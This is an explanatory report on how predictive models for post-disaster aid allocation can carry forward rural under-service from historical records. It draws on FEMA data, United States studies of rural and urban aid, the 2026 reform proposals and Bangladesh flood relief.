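# Algorithmic fairness in post-disaster aid allocation: how historical data carries forward the under-service of rural regions

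## How disaster aid is divided, and where a predictive model comes in

Post-disaster aid allocation is the division of money, goods and services among the places and people harmed by a flood, storm, earthquake or fire. Aid rarely covers every need, so governments and charities decide who comes first, using damage surveys, eligibility rules and considerable political judgement. Researchers have proposed adding predictive models, which are computer programs that find patterns in existing data, often records of earlier disasters, and use those patterns to rank places or households for help. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether such programs treat groups of people differently, and when a difference is unfair. If rural areas received less than they needed after past disasters, or if officials undercounted their losses, a model that learns from those records may recommend giving them too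 little again.

Aid money is getting scarcer, so how recipients are ranked matters more. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on modelling how people judge aid priorities, reports that official development assistance from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, and that humanitarian appeals that year raised $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested. It also cites the United Nations overview for 2026, which counts 239 million people in need and targets 135 million of them. About 100 million people are therefore left out of the plan before local officials begin ranking villages.

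### From damage to payment

The United States is a good first example because federal law fixes the steps and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes data on most of them. After a flood, the town or county surveys its own losses, and state and federal staff then verify the figures with local officials in a preliminary damage assessment. Brookings' *How do rural communities fit into FEMA’s disaster response and recovery?* (2026) points out that even the local survey requires staff and money that many rural governments lack. If the damage exceeds what the state can handle, the governor has 30 days from the incident to ask the president for a major disaster declaration. According to FEMA's *Disaster Declaration Process*, the request lists the areas and aid programmes the state wants included.

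FEMA's *How a Disaster Gets Declared* lists the factors the agency weighs before it makes a recommendation to the president. For repairs to public property, it subtracts insurance from the estimated cost, divides by the state's population and compares the result with a per-person indicator. It also considers heavy damage in particular localities, which can justify aid even when the statewide figure is low. For help to households, the factors include uninsured losses, casualties, unemployment and the state's own finances. The president has sole discretion over the decision. The state can appeal a refusal within 30 days, or ask for more counties or programmes to be added after an approval.

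A disaster declaration therefore records a decision and only indirectly reflects the damage. In March 2026, four tornadoes killed four people in southwest Michigan. Aldrich (2026) recounts in *Schools, Faith Groups, Libraries Step Up* that FEMA refused the governor's request for aid and then the appeal. He puts the refusal rate for major disaster requests at 26% in 2025, compared with an average of 15% over the past two decades. He also cites an Urban Institute analysis that found an approval rate in Donald Trump's second term of about 84% for states Trump had won in 2024 and about 42% for states he had lost. The White House denies that politics plays a part, and these raw rates don't account for differences in damage between approved and refused requests. Whatever the reason for the refusals, a dataset of declared disasters leaves out places like southwest Michigan.

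Once a disaster declaration makes household aid available in a county, residents can apply to FEMA's Individuals and Households Program. An inspector may check the loss, and FEMA then decides whether the applicant qualifies and for how much. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Individual Assistance Grants for Disaster Survivors* (2024) lists the conditions, which include a verified identity, qualifying citizenship or immigration status, and losses that insurance and other aid do not cover. Caps also limit many awards. In fiscal year 2024, they were $42,500 for housing and another $42,500 for other needs.

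Money for public works goes through more steps. Local governments usually pay for repairs first and claim the cost back, which is hard for a county with little cash. FEMA commits the funds to the state, which is responsible for passing them on, according to FEMA's notes on its grant data. The federal entry therefore records a commitment, and the county may not have received the money yet. Recovery and prevention money comes later still, through federal block grants, disaster loans and grants to reduce damage from the next event. Many of these programmes also require a declaration, so a county that misses the early decision can miss the later money too. This arrangement may change. CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access* reported in June 2026 on a proposal from a Trump-appointed panel that, according to the analysis, would shift more of the burden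 to states and localities.

Other countries and private charities order the steps differently but must also choose which areas and households to help. In Bangladesh, a Post-Disaster Needs Assessment (PDNA), an official estimate of damage, losses and recovery needs, serves as the damage survey. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, needed no declaration to start giving aid after Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025. It picked seven communities and invited residents to enrol through a web link or QR code. GiveDirectly's *How we got $650 to 2,500+ families 14 days after Jamaica’s storm* (2026) reports that most recipients knew someone who received nothing but whom they believed to be eligible. The usual reasons were missing documents, older residents' limited phone access, and expired sign-up links.

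### Four records, four quantities

Each of these steps leaves a record, and the records measure different things.

| Record | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Damage estimate | Loss that surveyors or inspectors found and valued | Places nobody surveyed, and losses without a price |
| Application | Who asked for help | People who did not know of the aid, could not apply or gave up |
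| Approval | Who met the rules, and for how much | Refused applicants, and needs that the rules do not cover |
| Payment | Money that reached someone | Approved money still on its way |

Need is what a household or area lacks for recovery, whether or not anyone recorded it, and it is different from all four. Suppose a household's home repairs will cost $30,000, the inspector verifies $18,000 of loss, and FEMA awards $12,000. FEMA's household file would list the household's "unmet need", defined as verified loss minus award, as $6,000, but the household would still be $18,000 short. A neighbour with the same loss who never applied would not be in the file. FEMA's *Individuals and Households Program* explains that the file covers only people who applied in a declared county, within the registration period, with damage from that disaster.

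The file is still attractive to model developers. FEMA's catalogue listed 25.9 million household records in September 2026, with reported damage, verified loss, reason for refusal and award side by side. No file of comparable size includes a measure of need, so developers tend to use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for an unmeasured one.

### How a prioritisation model works

A prioritisation model uses data about places to rank them for aid. Its input features are facts about each place, such as flood depth, poverty or distance from a town. Its target variable is the quantity it is trained to predict, such as past aid or damage in dollars. During training, the program adjusts a formula until its predictions are close to the target values in past cases. After a new flood, the formula gives each place a score, and sorting the scores produces the ranking. The budget determines how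 far down the ranking aid goes, and places below that cut-off wait or go without.

Suppose that a flood hits four villages and an agency has money for two. The agency has trained its model on the aid it paid per household after earlier floods, and training has produced this formula:

score = 200 × (flood depth in metres) − 5 × (distance from the district town in kilometres)

The minus sign is there because past relief decreased with distance. Suppose also that real need, which nobody measured, is $200 per household for each metre of water.

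| Village | Depth | Distance | Score | Rank | Need per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3.0 m | 5 km | 575 | 1 | $600 |
| Birch | 2.0 m | 10 km | 350 | 2 | $400 |
| Cedar | 2.5 m | 40 km | 300 | 3 | $500 |
| Dogwood | 1.0 m | 30 km | 50 | 4 | $200 |

Alder and Birch get the money, although Alder and Cedar need it most. The formula may predict past payments very well, but this causes the error, because the agency used to pay distant villages less. The cut-off then magnifies the error, because Birch gets help and Cedar gets none even though Birch leads by only 50 points. If there had been money for three villages, the same skewed scores would have picked the right three.

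Real proposals use more features and may combine the prediction with other measures. For example, *Toward Equitable Recovery* (Yesmin and Akter, 2025) proposes a model for Bangladesh that predicts flood damage in dollars and combines that prediction with a vulnerability score to rank sub-districts.

### What counts as rural

The analyst's definition of "rural" determines whether anyone notices Cedar's loss. Brookings counts every county outside a metropolitan area as rural, which covers 14% of the US population. GAO's *After Disaster Hits, Rural Communities Face Unique Challenges in Recovering* (2025), from the audit office of the US Congress, puts the rural population at more than 60 million, or about 20%. A county definition treats a farming community at the edge of a metropolitan county as urban, and a fair-sized town in a remote county as rural. Other analysts classify by village or by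 distance to the nearest town. Yesmin and Akter compare the *haor*, the low wetland basins of north-eastern Bangladesh that flood every year, with everywhere else, which divides places more by landscape than by remoteness.

Whether the same allocation among the four villages shows a disparity depends on how the villages are grouped. If "rural" means living in a village, all four are rural and there is no urban group to compare them with. If it means more than 20 km from town, the model serves both of the near villages and neither of the distant ones. If Birch and Cedar lie in a wetland and the other two do not, one village in each group gets aid, so comparing wetland with dry land shows no disparity.

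### Less aid for the same need

Under-service, as the term applies here, means receiving less aid than other places with the same need. Rural areas are under-served if, at a given level of need *n*,

average aid (rural, need = *n*) < average aid (urban, need = *n*).

Population shares cannot show whether aid is divided fairly. If a flood destroys half the homes in a valley and a tenth of those in a town, giving both places $100 per resident is equal per head but leaves the valley badly under-served. Shares of county designations can make rural areas look over-served, because a designation counts a county once, whatever its size. Brookings finds that rural counties made up 63% of county designations under major disaster declarations between 2016 and 2025, with 14% of the population. It also reports that the nearly 1,700 rural counties with some kind of declaration were 86% of all rural counties.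 That implies a little under 2,000 rural counties out of roughly 3,100 in the country, which is also about 63%. The designation figure therefore mostly reflects how many rural counties exist, and it contains no information about dollars or need.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Past aid may have been unequal, the data may record that inequality, and a model may repeat it. Any of these claims can be true without the others, although discussions of this subject often treat them as one.

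To show that past aid was unequal, an analyst must measure need independently of the aid process, for example with a household survey. Suppose a town and a distant village each lose $1,000 per household. Official surveyors record all of the town's loss but only half of the village's, and the agency pays 50 cents for each recorded dollar. The town gets $500 per household and the village gets $250. An analyst with only the official files would see that both received the same share of their recorded losses, and would find no inequality. A model trained on those files would still learn the village's low figures, whether it predicted damage or payments.

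Where the records do contain a shortfall, a model repeats it only if the skewed data is used in its target variable or features. A program that estimates roof damage from aerial images, for example, does not use payment records, so it would not repeat a shortfall in them. A model can also under-serve rural places without any history of unequal aid, for instance if it relies on mobile phone data and fewer remote households own phones. Testing whether a model repeats a past shortfall therefore means working out who would receive aid under the model, then comparing that list both with need and with the results of the procedure it would replace.

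### What is in use, and what is only proposed

Machine learning already helps responders measure damage. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, a system in Florida assessed buildings from drone images. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) explains that such a system was needed because drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of imagery a day, far too much for experts to examine. In 2025, FEMA was still developing a way to estimate the extent of a disaster within 72 hours from models and remote sensing, according to its *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs*. In Jamaica, an assessment with Microsoft AI put the share of damaged buildings as high as 76% in storm-hit areas, according to Direct Relief's *Using Technology to Measure Power Outages, Critical Infrastructure Damage After Hurricane Melissa* (2025). These systems estimate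 damage, but people still decide how to divide the aid.

GiveDirectly has used such estimates to help choose recipients. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, it combined damage assessments from Google's SKAI tool with the user base of a benefits app and offered $700 to people in damaged areas, according to Communications of the ACM. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton, it used a Google tool to find places with both poverty and storm damage, according to Fortune (2024), and paid 1,636 families, according to GiveDirectly's *Cash Relief for Hurricane Survivors* (2024). In Jamaica, it considered SKAI's assessments, poverty and access to other aid, and paid about $650 each to more than 2,500 families. In Nigeria, flood forecasts triggered the payments, as GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) describes. These allocations are small compared with a national relief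 programme.

The best-known household-level case is Novissi, a pandemic cash programme in Togo that used phone data to rank people and reach the poorest 29%. According to Nowak's summary, it missed 53% of eligible households in the rural evaluation. The government's geographic alternatives would have missed 55 to 67%. Scoring households on a full set of characteristics would have missed about 37%, but it required a social registry that Togo did not have.

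Other systems are not yet in use. Nowak's own model had been trained only on a synthetic population by November 2026, and Yesmin and Akter tested theirs on data from a past flood. Occhino (2026) reports in *After the Palisades fire, a founder built AI to help survivors* that the start-up behind AidFinder was still looking for a state to buy the product, which matches survivors with aid programmes and prepares their applications. AidFinder would change who appears in the application records more than who ranks first.

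FEMA's account of the declaration process includes no predictive ranking of areas. The systems in use described here predict damage, flooding or poverty, and none was trained on past relief payments. A model that is trained on relief records and then determines the next allocation is still a proposal.

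## What United States records show about rural and urban aid

FEMA's files contain no measure of need, so American researchers have compared rural and urban aid per resident, per county, per grant recipient or per request. The results depend heavily on which basis they choose.

### Public Assistance by resident, by county and by damage

Public Assistance is the FEMA programme that pays governments and some non-profit organisations to clear debris and repair roads, utilities and other public works. According to Brookings, the programme granted over $48 billion for disasters declared between 2016 and 2025 in the 50 states and Washington, D.C., excluding COVID-19. Over $7 billion went directly to rural counties and nearly $20 billion to state governments. The remaining $21 billion or so presumably went to metropolitan counties. States spend some of their money in rural areas, for example on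 a state road that crosses a rural county, but the federal data do not show how much.

Rural counties have 14% of the population and directly received about 15% of the money, which would be proportionate if states spent none of the money paid to them in rural areas. If states spent all of it there, the rural share would be about 56%, so the true figure could be anywhere between 15% and 56%. Counties directly received about $28 billion, of which about 25% went to rural counties. The table compares that 25% with three possible denominators.

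| Denominator | Rural share | Metropolitan share | Rural aid per unit, relative to metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 14% | 86% | about 2 times |
| County designations, all declarations | 58% | 42% | about 0.24 times |
| Dollars of damage | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The first ratio is (25 ÷ 14) ÷ (75 ÷ 86), and the second is (25 ÷ 58) ÷ (75 ÷ 42). Both use rounded totals. The second uses 58% because Public Assistance can follow either an emergency declaration or a major disaster declaration. Using the 63% for major disasters alone lowers the second ratio to about a fifth.

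Rural counties received about twice as much per resident as metropolitan counties, but about a quarter as much per designation. Neither figure is evidence of unfairness. A rural county may have many miles of road for each resident, which raises the repair bill per person. It also has fewer public buildings and pipes than a city, so a typical designation would bring it less money even if FEMA treated every dollar of damage alike.

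Aid per dollar of damage would be a better measure, but Brookings does not report damage separately for rural and metropolitan counties. If rural counties suffered 25% of the damage to county property, both groups received the same amount per dollar of damage. If the rural share was 40%, rural counties received half as much per dollar as metropolitan counties, and if it was 15%, they received almost twice as much.

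Public Assistance normally reimburses at least 75% of a project's eligible cost, so aid per dollar of *approved* cost should look similar everywhere. Using approved costs to measure damage could therefore hide a rural shortfall, which would appear in repairs that never became approved projects, perhaps because a county couldn't document the damage or pay its share.

The Brookings totals also exclude five US territories and tribal governments, because their records do not match county records. The territories received nearly $60 billion in Public Assistance over the same period, more than all 50 states together, and 62.6% of it went to Puerto Rico. The programme pays out over many years, so the totals are probably least complete for recent disasters such as Hurricane Helene, which caused nearly $60 billion of damage in a mostly rural part of North Carolina.

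An older comparison by size of disaster has a similar weakness. Investigate Midwest's *Out of sight is out of mind* (2019) reports that smaller disasters made up more than 60% of federal declarations between 2003 and 2018 but received at least $57.3 billion less in Public Assistance than larger ones. A fair system would also produce some gap, because smaller disasters do less damage. Many small disasters are also urban, so the gap doesn't directly compare rural and urban aid.

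### Mitigation grants: less money per recipient

The Hazard Mitigation Grant Program pays for work that reduces damage from future disasters, such as raising a house or buying it and clearing the land. Kijin Seong, Clare Losey and Donghwan Gu (2021) studied the program's payments between 1989 and 2018. They started with 39,261 properties that had received a grant after floods and other water-related disasters, and modeled those with complete records. According to the Urban Institute's *Federal Resources to Mitigate Natural Disasters Aren't Equitably Distributed*, rural recipients got about 5.7% less on average than urban ones.

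The researchers used a multilevel model, a regression that groups properties by county and can account for characteristics of both. The rural gap remained after they adjusted for the type and condition of the property, the county's social and physical vulnerability, and climate. This is better evidence of a rural difference than a raw total, although there are reasons to interpret it cautiously.

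Property value is probably still part of the explanation. Grants were larger in areas with higher median home values, and in communities that focused on buying or moving homes rather than keeping residents in place. When a government buys a house, the payment depends on the price of that house, which the area median only approximates. The researchers also found that properties with major damage received 16.3% less than those with minor damage. This would be very strange if grants followed need, but it could happen if the badly damaged homes were cheap and the lightly damaged ones expensive.

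Race is less likely to explain the rural gap. Grants increased with the white share of a county's population, which should have helped rural counties because they are whiter than urban ones on average.

Rural projects finished sooner than urban ones, and communities with few resources for mitigation had longer projects whether they were rural or urban. The 5.7% gap covers only properties that received a grant, because the study included no others. Counties that never applied are missing from the comparison, and the larger rural disadvantage may be among them.

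### Buyouts: different answers at different scales

Research on flood buyouts looks at which places take part. In a buyout, an owner agrees to sell a flood-prone property to the government, which then keeps the land as open space. *Managed retreat through voluntary buyouts of flood-prone properties* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) examined 43,633 FEMA-funded purchases in 1,148 counties between 1989 and 2017. City or county governments ran 94% of them.

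The researchers first compared 1,087 counties that had locally run buyouts with 2,019 counties that had none. The buyout counties had higher incomes and larger, denser populations. This fits the idea that a local government needs staff and money to apply for a grant and manage the purchases.

They then compared 2,807 ZIP code areas that had buyouts with 13,911 that did not, all within the buyout counties. Here the pattern reversed, and the areas with buyouts had lower incomes and lower population density than the rest of their counties. They also had greater racial diversity. Sparsely populated counties were less likely to have a buyout programme, but within the counties that had one, purchases were more common in the sparser areas. Some of those areas may be suburbs of a large city, so low density within a county doesn't necessarily mean that an area is rural.

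The county comparison can make counties with more houses look better served even when every owner has the same chance of a buyout. Mach and colleagues counted a county as a buyout county if it had even one purchase, which is more likely where there are more houses. If each flood-prone house had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a buyout, a county with 5,000 such houses would be almost certain to have at least one buyout, while a county with 100 would have about a 10% chance.

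The researchers partly addressed this with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They used it to classify counties as with or without buyouts, based on their flood exposure, damage and social characteristics. It misclassified 23% of counties overall and 40% of those with buyouts. Past flood damage, population and population density were the most useful variables, but this ranking does not show how much less likely a rural county is to have a buyout than an urban one after the same flood.

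It's also unclear whether more buyouts should count as better service. Owners sell voluntarily, and some want to, but others may sell because no one will pay for repairs and they have no other affordable option. The average project also took 5.7 years from the disaster to its formal close.

The datasets in the buyout and mitigation studies probably overlap heavily, because the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program funded about 39,000 of the purchases that Mach and colleagues examined. The two studies should therefore not count as independent findings.

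### Refused requests for household aid

Places that asked for aid and got none may concern model developers most. NBC News counted refusals of Individual Assistance, FEMA's aid to households, from autumn 2018 to autumn 2021. According to The Rural Blog's *FEMA less likely to approve individual aid* (2022), which summarises the count, the government refused 33 requests, nearly 40% of those that states made. FEMA had estimated that meeting the refused requests would cost $107.5 million, or about $3.3 million each.

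Official figures support the overall refusal rate. GAO's *Disaster Assistance* (2025) reports that presidents approved household aid for at least some counties in 56 of 102 requests in fiscal years 2015 to 2018 and in 78 of 126 in 2020 to 2023. The refusal rates were therefore 45% and 38%. FEMA officials attributed the increase in approvals to more severe disasters rather than to the agency's 2019 revision of its criteria.

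The rural part of the NBC finding is harder to assess. Refusals most often followed disasters that were rural or covered only a few counties, but showing that rural requests did worse would also require the number of rural requests that were approved. For example, a 70% rural share of refused requests would suggest a disadvantage if the rural share of approved requests were 40%, but not if it were also 70%. The comparison would also have to account for the amount of damage, since FEMA officials say the most common reason for refusal is that the state can cope alone.

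FEMA decides whether to approve household aid partly by using a cost-to-capacity ratio, the estimated cost of the aid in dollars divided by the state's total taxable resources in millions of dollars. In an example that GAO takes from FEMA's guidance, $2 million of aid in a state with $30 billion of resources gives a ratio of 66.7. The same amount of aid in a state with $300 billion gives 6.7. A higher ratio makes approval more likely, so two identical villages can have very different prospects because one is in a richer or larger state. The ratio puts rural areas of large states at a disadvantage but helps small rural states.

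Some refusals don't imply under-service, because the residents were well insured or the damaged houses were second homes. Officials in one FEMA region told GAO about a refusal after a disaster that mainly damaged resorts and holiday homes. But insurance is unlikely to explain most of the refusals in the NBC count. In two-thirds of the refused communities, fewer than half of the affected residents had insurance, and nearly all of these communities had poverty rates above the national average.

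The partisan gap in approvals makes recent records even harder to interpret. An Associated Press analysis, reported in Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026), found a similar gap and also slower approvals under Trump. Because rural areas tend to vote Republican, a partisan difference in refusals since 2025 could look like a difference between rural and urban areas, or a partisan advantage could hide a rural disadvantage.

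### Poverty, property value and staff

Averages for rural counties can also hide large differences among the people who live there. In some of the more rural North Carolina counties that Helene hit hardest, homeowners with the highest incomes received two to three times as much FEMA housing aid as those with lower incomes, according to an analysis by the news organisations ProPublica and The Assembly (Hawes and Larson, 2025, *Arduous and Unequal*). ProPublica describes the disparity as especially stark in mountainous Yancey County.

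FEMA's rules don't base the amount of housing aid on income. Richer owners may have had larger repair bills because their houses were bigger or more expensive, and they may also have found the application easier to complete. The comparison is between households in the same rural counties, so it shows that a county could receive an adequate total while its poorer residents received too little, but not that rural people received less than urban people. FEMA's own analyses point to an income gap well beyond North Carolina. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2021) described internal documents in which the agency had found low-income survivors less likely than richer ones to get crucial emergency aid.

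These comparisons don't establish how much of the rural disadvantage is due to poverty, property values or staffing. Only the mitigation-grant study adjusts for property values and social vulnerability together, and a gap of about 5.7% remains. The Brookings totals and the NBC count make no such adjustment. Mach and colleagues had no direct measure of local staffing, so they used county income and population as stand-ins for a government's capacity. They therefore can't separate the effect of a staff shortage from that of being small or rural, because the same number represents both.

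Emergency management staffing varies widely between states. Congressional Research Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026) cites a survey in which full-time emergency management and homeland security staff ranged from 22 in Wyoming to 1,878 in California. In fiscal year 2025, 1,191 of 8,612 full-time state positions were vacant. A study with county-level data on staffing, damage and aid could test whether well-staffed rural counties do as well as cities. FEMA has tried to fill some of the staffing gap with a Small State and Rural Advocate, who helps states prepare requests. It appointed a full-time advocate in November 2023, but when GAO interviewed officials in FEMA's ten regions the following year, those in five didn't know the position existed.

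Whether to adjust for staffing depends on the question. An analyst asking whether FEMA treats a rural application differently from an identical urban one should hold staffing and property value constant. Under-service is broader because it compares places with the same *need*. Suppose two counties each lose a $2 million bridge, and one gets no federal money because its only clerk missed the deadline. Adjusting for staffing would explain the difference, but the county would still be $2 million short. The same applies to poverty and cheap housing when they reduce aid without reducing need. The gap between rural and urban aid can therefore be small after adjustment even when rural areas are greatly under-served.

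The American evidence indicates that rural recipients of one kind of grant got somewhat less, and that several application rules and funding requirements are harder for small governments to meet. It doesn't establish that rural areas generally get less aid for the same level of need, and the Public Assistance figures show more aid per resident in rural areas.

### What the 2026 reform proposals would change

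Future relief records may follow different rules. The FEMA Review Council, which Trump established in January 2025, approved proposals on May 7, 2026 that would change which disasters qualify for federal aid and how much households can receive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration could change the criteria for declaring a disaster on its own, but many of the changes to grant programmes would probably require legislation. Davidson (2026), in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*, reported that a separate House bill with some similar ideas had passed committee but had not reached a floor vote by July. In August, Cameron Hamilton became the first permanent FEMA administrator of Trump's second term. Frank (2026), in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*, took the appointment as a sign of changes to come.

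The council wants to raise the statewide damage indicator for Public Assistance from $1.94 to $2.99 per resident. National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026) gives the current figure as $1.97, so the increase is a little over 50% either way. The indicator would rise from $1.1 million of damage to $1.7 million in Wyoming, which has about 580,000 people, and from $77 million to $118 million in California, which has about 39.5 million. A flood causing $20 million of damage in one rural county would exceed the indicator in Wyoming and fall far below it in California, before and after the change, although the indicator alone does not decide a request.

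The council calculated that 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would have fallen short of the higher indicator. The American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change* puts this at about 16 fewer declarations and $113 million less federal spending a year. That is roughly $7 million per disaster, so the change would mostly exclude small disasters. The national saving would be only about 2% of average yearly Public Assistance, based on Brookings' total, but $7 million could be a heavy burden for a small county.

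There is a reasonable case for raising the thresholds. GAO and FEMA have both concluded that the present ones are too low, according to the Congressional Research Service. Dominik Lett of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours market-based policies, argues in Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) that a higher bar would encourage states to prepare for disasters themselves. The effect on rural areas would depend on whether states replaced the lost money. If they did not, small and rural counties would be the most exposed, according to Mattson's analysis for the National Association of Counties, *FEMA review council releases final report recommending sweeping changes*. Counting how many of the 29% were mainly rural disasters would help to test this.

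FEMA may already have begun the change. In *FEMA Review Council Report*, an analysis for the advocacy group Texas Appleseed, Duffy and Sloan note that FEMA told the New York Times it had adjusted the threshold for inflation more than a week before the council published its report.

For public works, the council would replace repayment of actual costs with an early lump sum to the state, calculated from measurements such as wind speed, flood depth and population. Faster payment could help rural counties that can't afford to pay for repairs and wait for reimbursement, provided the state passed the money on. But the same wind speed does more damage where roads and buildings are weak. Michael Méndez, a former member of FEMA's National Advisory Council, told NPR that poor and rural areas with a history of low investment could lose out for this reason. According to Duffy and Sloan, the minimum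 federal share would also fall from 75% to 50%, though governments that met performance targets could receive up to 75%. Well-staffed governments would presumably meet those targets more easily.

Household aid would change even more. Only people whose homes were destroyed or uninhabitable would qualify. After the July 2025 floods in Central Texas, 34.3% of applicants described their homes that way. Renters would receive up to six months' rent according to Mattson, or up to three according to Duffy and Sloan. Homeowners would receive a single payment of up to 15% of the home's assessed value, capped at $150,000. Today's caps are $44,800 for housing and $44,800 for other needs, regardless of the home's value.

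Suppose two uninsured families each need $45,000 to make their homes habitable again. One home is worth $300,000 and the other, in a cheaper rural area, is worth $120,000. Under the proposal, the first family could receive the full $45,000 and the second no more than $18,000. The formula itself would underserve rural areas wherever homes there are cheaper, though poor urban homeowners would face the same problem.

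## What relief records show in Bangladesh and other countries

Researchers studying relief outside the United States have mostly tried to explain why some places receive more than others, testing factors such as news coverage, party politics and road access. Few studies compare rural and urban places directly. But remote places may have worse roads and fewer newspapers, so these explanations can show how a rural shortfall might enter relief records.

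### The 2022 floods in north-eastern Bangladesh

In June 2022, flash floods covered about 94% of Sunamganj district and 84% of neighbouring Sylhet district, affecting around 7.2 million people in the north-east. Yesmin and Akter's damage model uses data from these floods. Sunamganj lies largely in the haor wetlands, while Sylhet district contains the region's largest city, so the two districts allow a rough comparison between rural and urban areas.

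The Needs Assessment Working Group's *Gap Analysis* (2022) assessed what help was still missing that November. The group, led by the government's disaster department and the charity CARE, held focus groups with residents in the affected upazilas, or sub-districts, consulted government bodies and charities in the districts, and reviewed existing data. Focus groups are a useful check on relief records because residents can describe needs that no agency recorded. They are less useful for comparing places, because people in one upazila may call a shortage severe when people elsewhere would call the same shortage moderate.

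Aid agencies asked for $58.4 million for the whole region but had raised only $13.73 million by 20 October, according to HCTT's *Flash Flood Humanitarian Response Plan 2022* (2022), a monitoring summary from the team that coordinates humanitarian agencies in Bangladesh. HCTT also reported that 23.5% of the most vulnerable families received support, but this is exactly the percentage of the requested money that had been raised. The plan aimed to reach 1,521,741 people, according to PreventionWeb, and HCTT counted 651,230 people reached. If all of them belonged to the target group, coverage was about 43%, and a developer who used 23.5% as the share of households served would understate it by nearly half.

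Shelter Cluster Bangladesh's *Flash Flood 2022 Response Update* (2022) gives the number of people covered by shelter aid in each district and the district's share of $1.42 million in funds. The last column of the table divides each district's funds by the number of people covered.

| District | People covered | Share of funds | Funds per person covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunamganj | 60,715 | 32.4% | about $7.60 |
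| Sylhet | 55,254 | 47.1% | about $12.10 |
| Netrakona | 13,667 | 12.0% | about $12.50 |
| Habiganj | 2,586 | 7.5% | about $41 |

The district figures do not show a consistent advantage for districts with a large city. Sylhet, which has one, received about 60% more per person than Sunamganj, but Netrakona and Habiganj, which do not, received more per person than Sylhet. The type of aid may explain much of the variation. Shelter Cluster Bangladesh's *Bangladesh Flash Flood 2022* (2022) shows that 74% of the people covered got emergency shelter items and 19% got help with reconstruction, which costs more. A district where agencies rebuilt a few houses would have high spending per person even if most of its homeless families got nothing. To compare the districts fairly, an analyst would need to know how many people in each had lost their homes. The shelter figures also omit Moulvibazar, which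 HCTT lists among the five worst-hit districts.

The response also looks much more complete when measured by people covered than by money. In the four districts in the table, agencies had covered 53% of the 250,000 people they planned to help but had 8% of the money they needed. Two-thirds of the coverage was still in progress. These records count a family with emergency items the same as a family with a repaired house, so a model trained on them would treat both families' needs as met.

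District totals can't show what happened in remote villages. The Daily Star's *Floods in northeast* (2022) reports from private relief boats that, in late June, were the first to reach some of the most remote villages in Gowainghat and Jaintiapur. In one Jaintiapur village, a woman had lived on flattened rice for nine days. A local official in Companiganj had received one tonne of rice and 70 sacks of food for about 4,000 people. Other officials insisted they had enough, including one whose area had 24 sacks of rice for 1,100 families.

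These accounts are good evidence of hardship, but towns may have been short of food too. Government relief across the flooded region came to only 6.6 taka (about 7 US cents) and less than half a kilogram of rice per affected person. On one day for which the newspaper cites ministry data, Sylhet district received the least food aid.

Much of the crowdfunded relief carried by private boats went uncounted, and some of it went to villages that the government had not reached. Official records would show those villages as having received nothing, and so could overstate their shortfall.

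### Prevention money across 483 sub-districts

The results for Bangladesh's regular spending are more favourable. *The Determinants of Subnational Public Spending Allocation for Disaster Risk Reduction* (Karim and Noy, 2020) examines how the central government divided money among 483 upazilas from fiscal year 2010–11 to 2013–14. The study included three programmes that build or repair infrastructure, two of which pay workers in food or cash. It also included two programmes that give households food without requiring work. The average allocation was 28.9 taka per resident, or about 34 US cents.

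The researchers wanted to know whether money followed risk, poverty or politics. They measured flood risk with an index:

flood risk = (variability of monsoon rainfall) × (1 if at least half the upazila flooded in 1998, otherwise 0).

They then used regression to estimate how funding changed with each factor while holding the others constant. Their main method, a Tobit model, accounts for the many upazilas that received nothing. As a check, they also ran an ordinary regression, whose results are easier to interpret as amounts of money.

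In that check, an upazila with a flood risk one standard deviation above the average received about 7 taka more per resident, and one with a poverty rate that far above the average received about 9 taka more. These differences are sizeable compared with the average of 29 taka, but both estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. Upazilas in the coastal zone received about 29 taka more than others with similar risk and poverty.

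Karim and Noy estimate that upazilas in the two largest cities, Dhaka and Chittagong, received about 31 taka less per resident than other upazilas. They also report lower funding there in their conclusion, although they state in their abstract that closeness to these cities made no difference. Funding was lower partly because two of the largest programmes were designed for rural works. The comparison is also crude, because only about 4% of upazilas count as part of the two cities and the remaining 96% include both market towns and isolated wetlands.

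Karim and Noy include a separate variable for the central upazila of each district, which is a better test of whether towns receive more relief because these upazilas usually have more people and industry. They received an estimated 11 taka more per resident than other upazilas, but the margin of error runs from about 4 taka less to 25 taka more, so the data are compatible with no advantage or a large one.

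The finding on politics is similarly uncertain. Upazilas whose member of parliament belonged to the ruling party received an estimated 7 taka less than others, with a margin of error from 22 taka less to 8 taka more. Karim and Noy found no sign of favouritism but could not rule out an advantage worth more than a quarter of the average allocation.

### Why relief after a flood may follow other rules

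Karim and Noy's results don't necessarily apply to emergency relief. The two programmes closest to relief, which give food without requiring work, made up only about 27% of the average allocation. Flood risk was not a statistically significant predictor of their funding. This doesn't rule out a link, because the estimated effect was almost the same as for the work programmes and its margin of error was more than twice as wide. One upazila received 922 taka per resident through a food programme that averaged 6 taka, and a few such extremes can make any pattern hard to detect.

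The larger problem is that Karim and Noy's data on upazilas leave out most of the money provided after a major disaster. They note that regular spending was comparatively low in 2004 and 2007, years of a catastrophic flood and a severe cyclone, when recovery projects and foreign aid provided most of the funds.

Officials also use different information for prevention and relief spending. They can plan prevention with poverty rates and flood maps that exist before the year begins. Relief depends on damage reports that arrive within days, and an upazila with no working phone or passable road may report late. The flood risk index uses rainfall from June to September, so it would miss flash floods in the north-east in May, such as the first wave of 2022.

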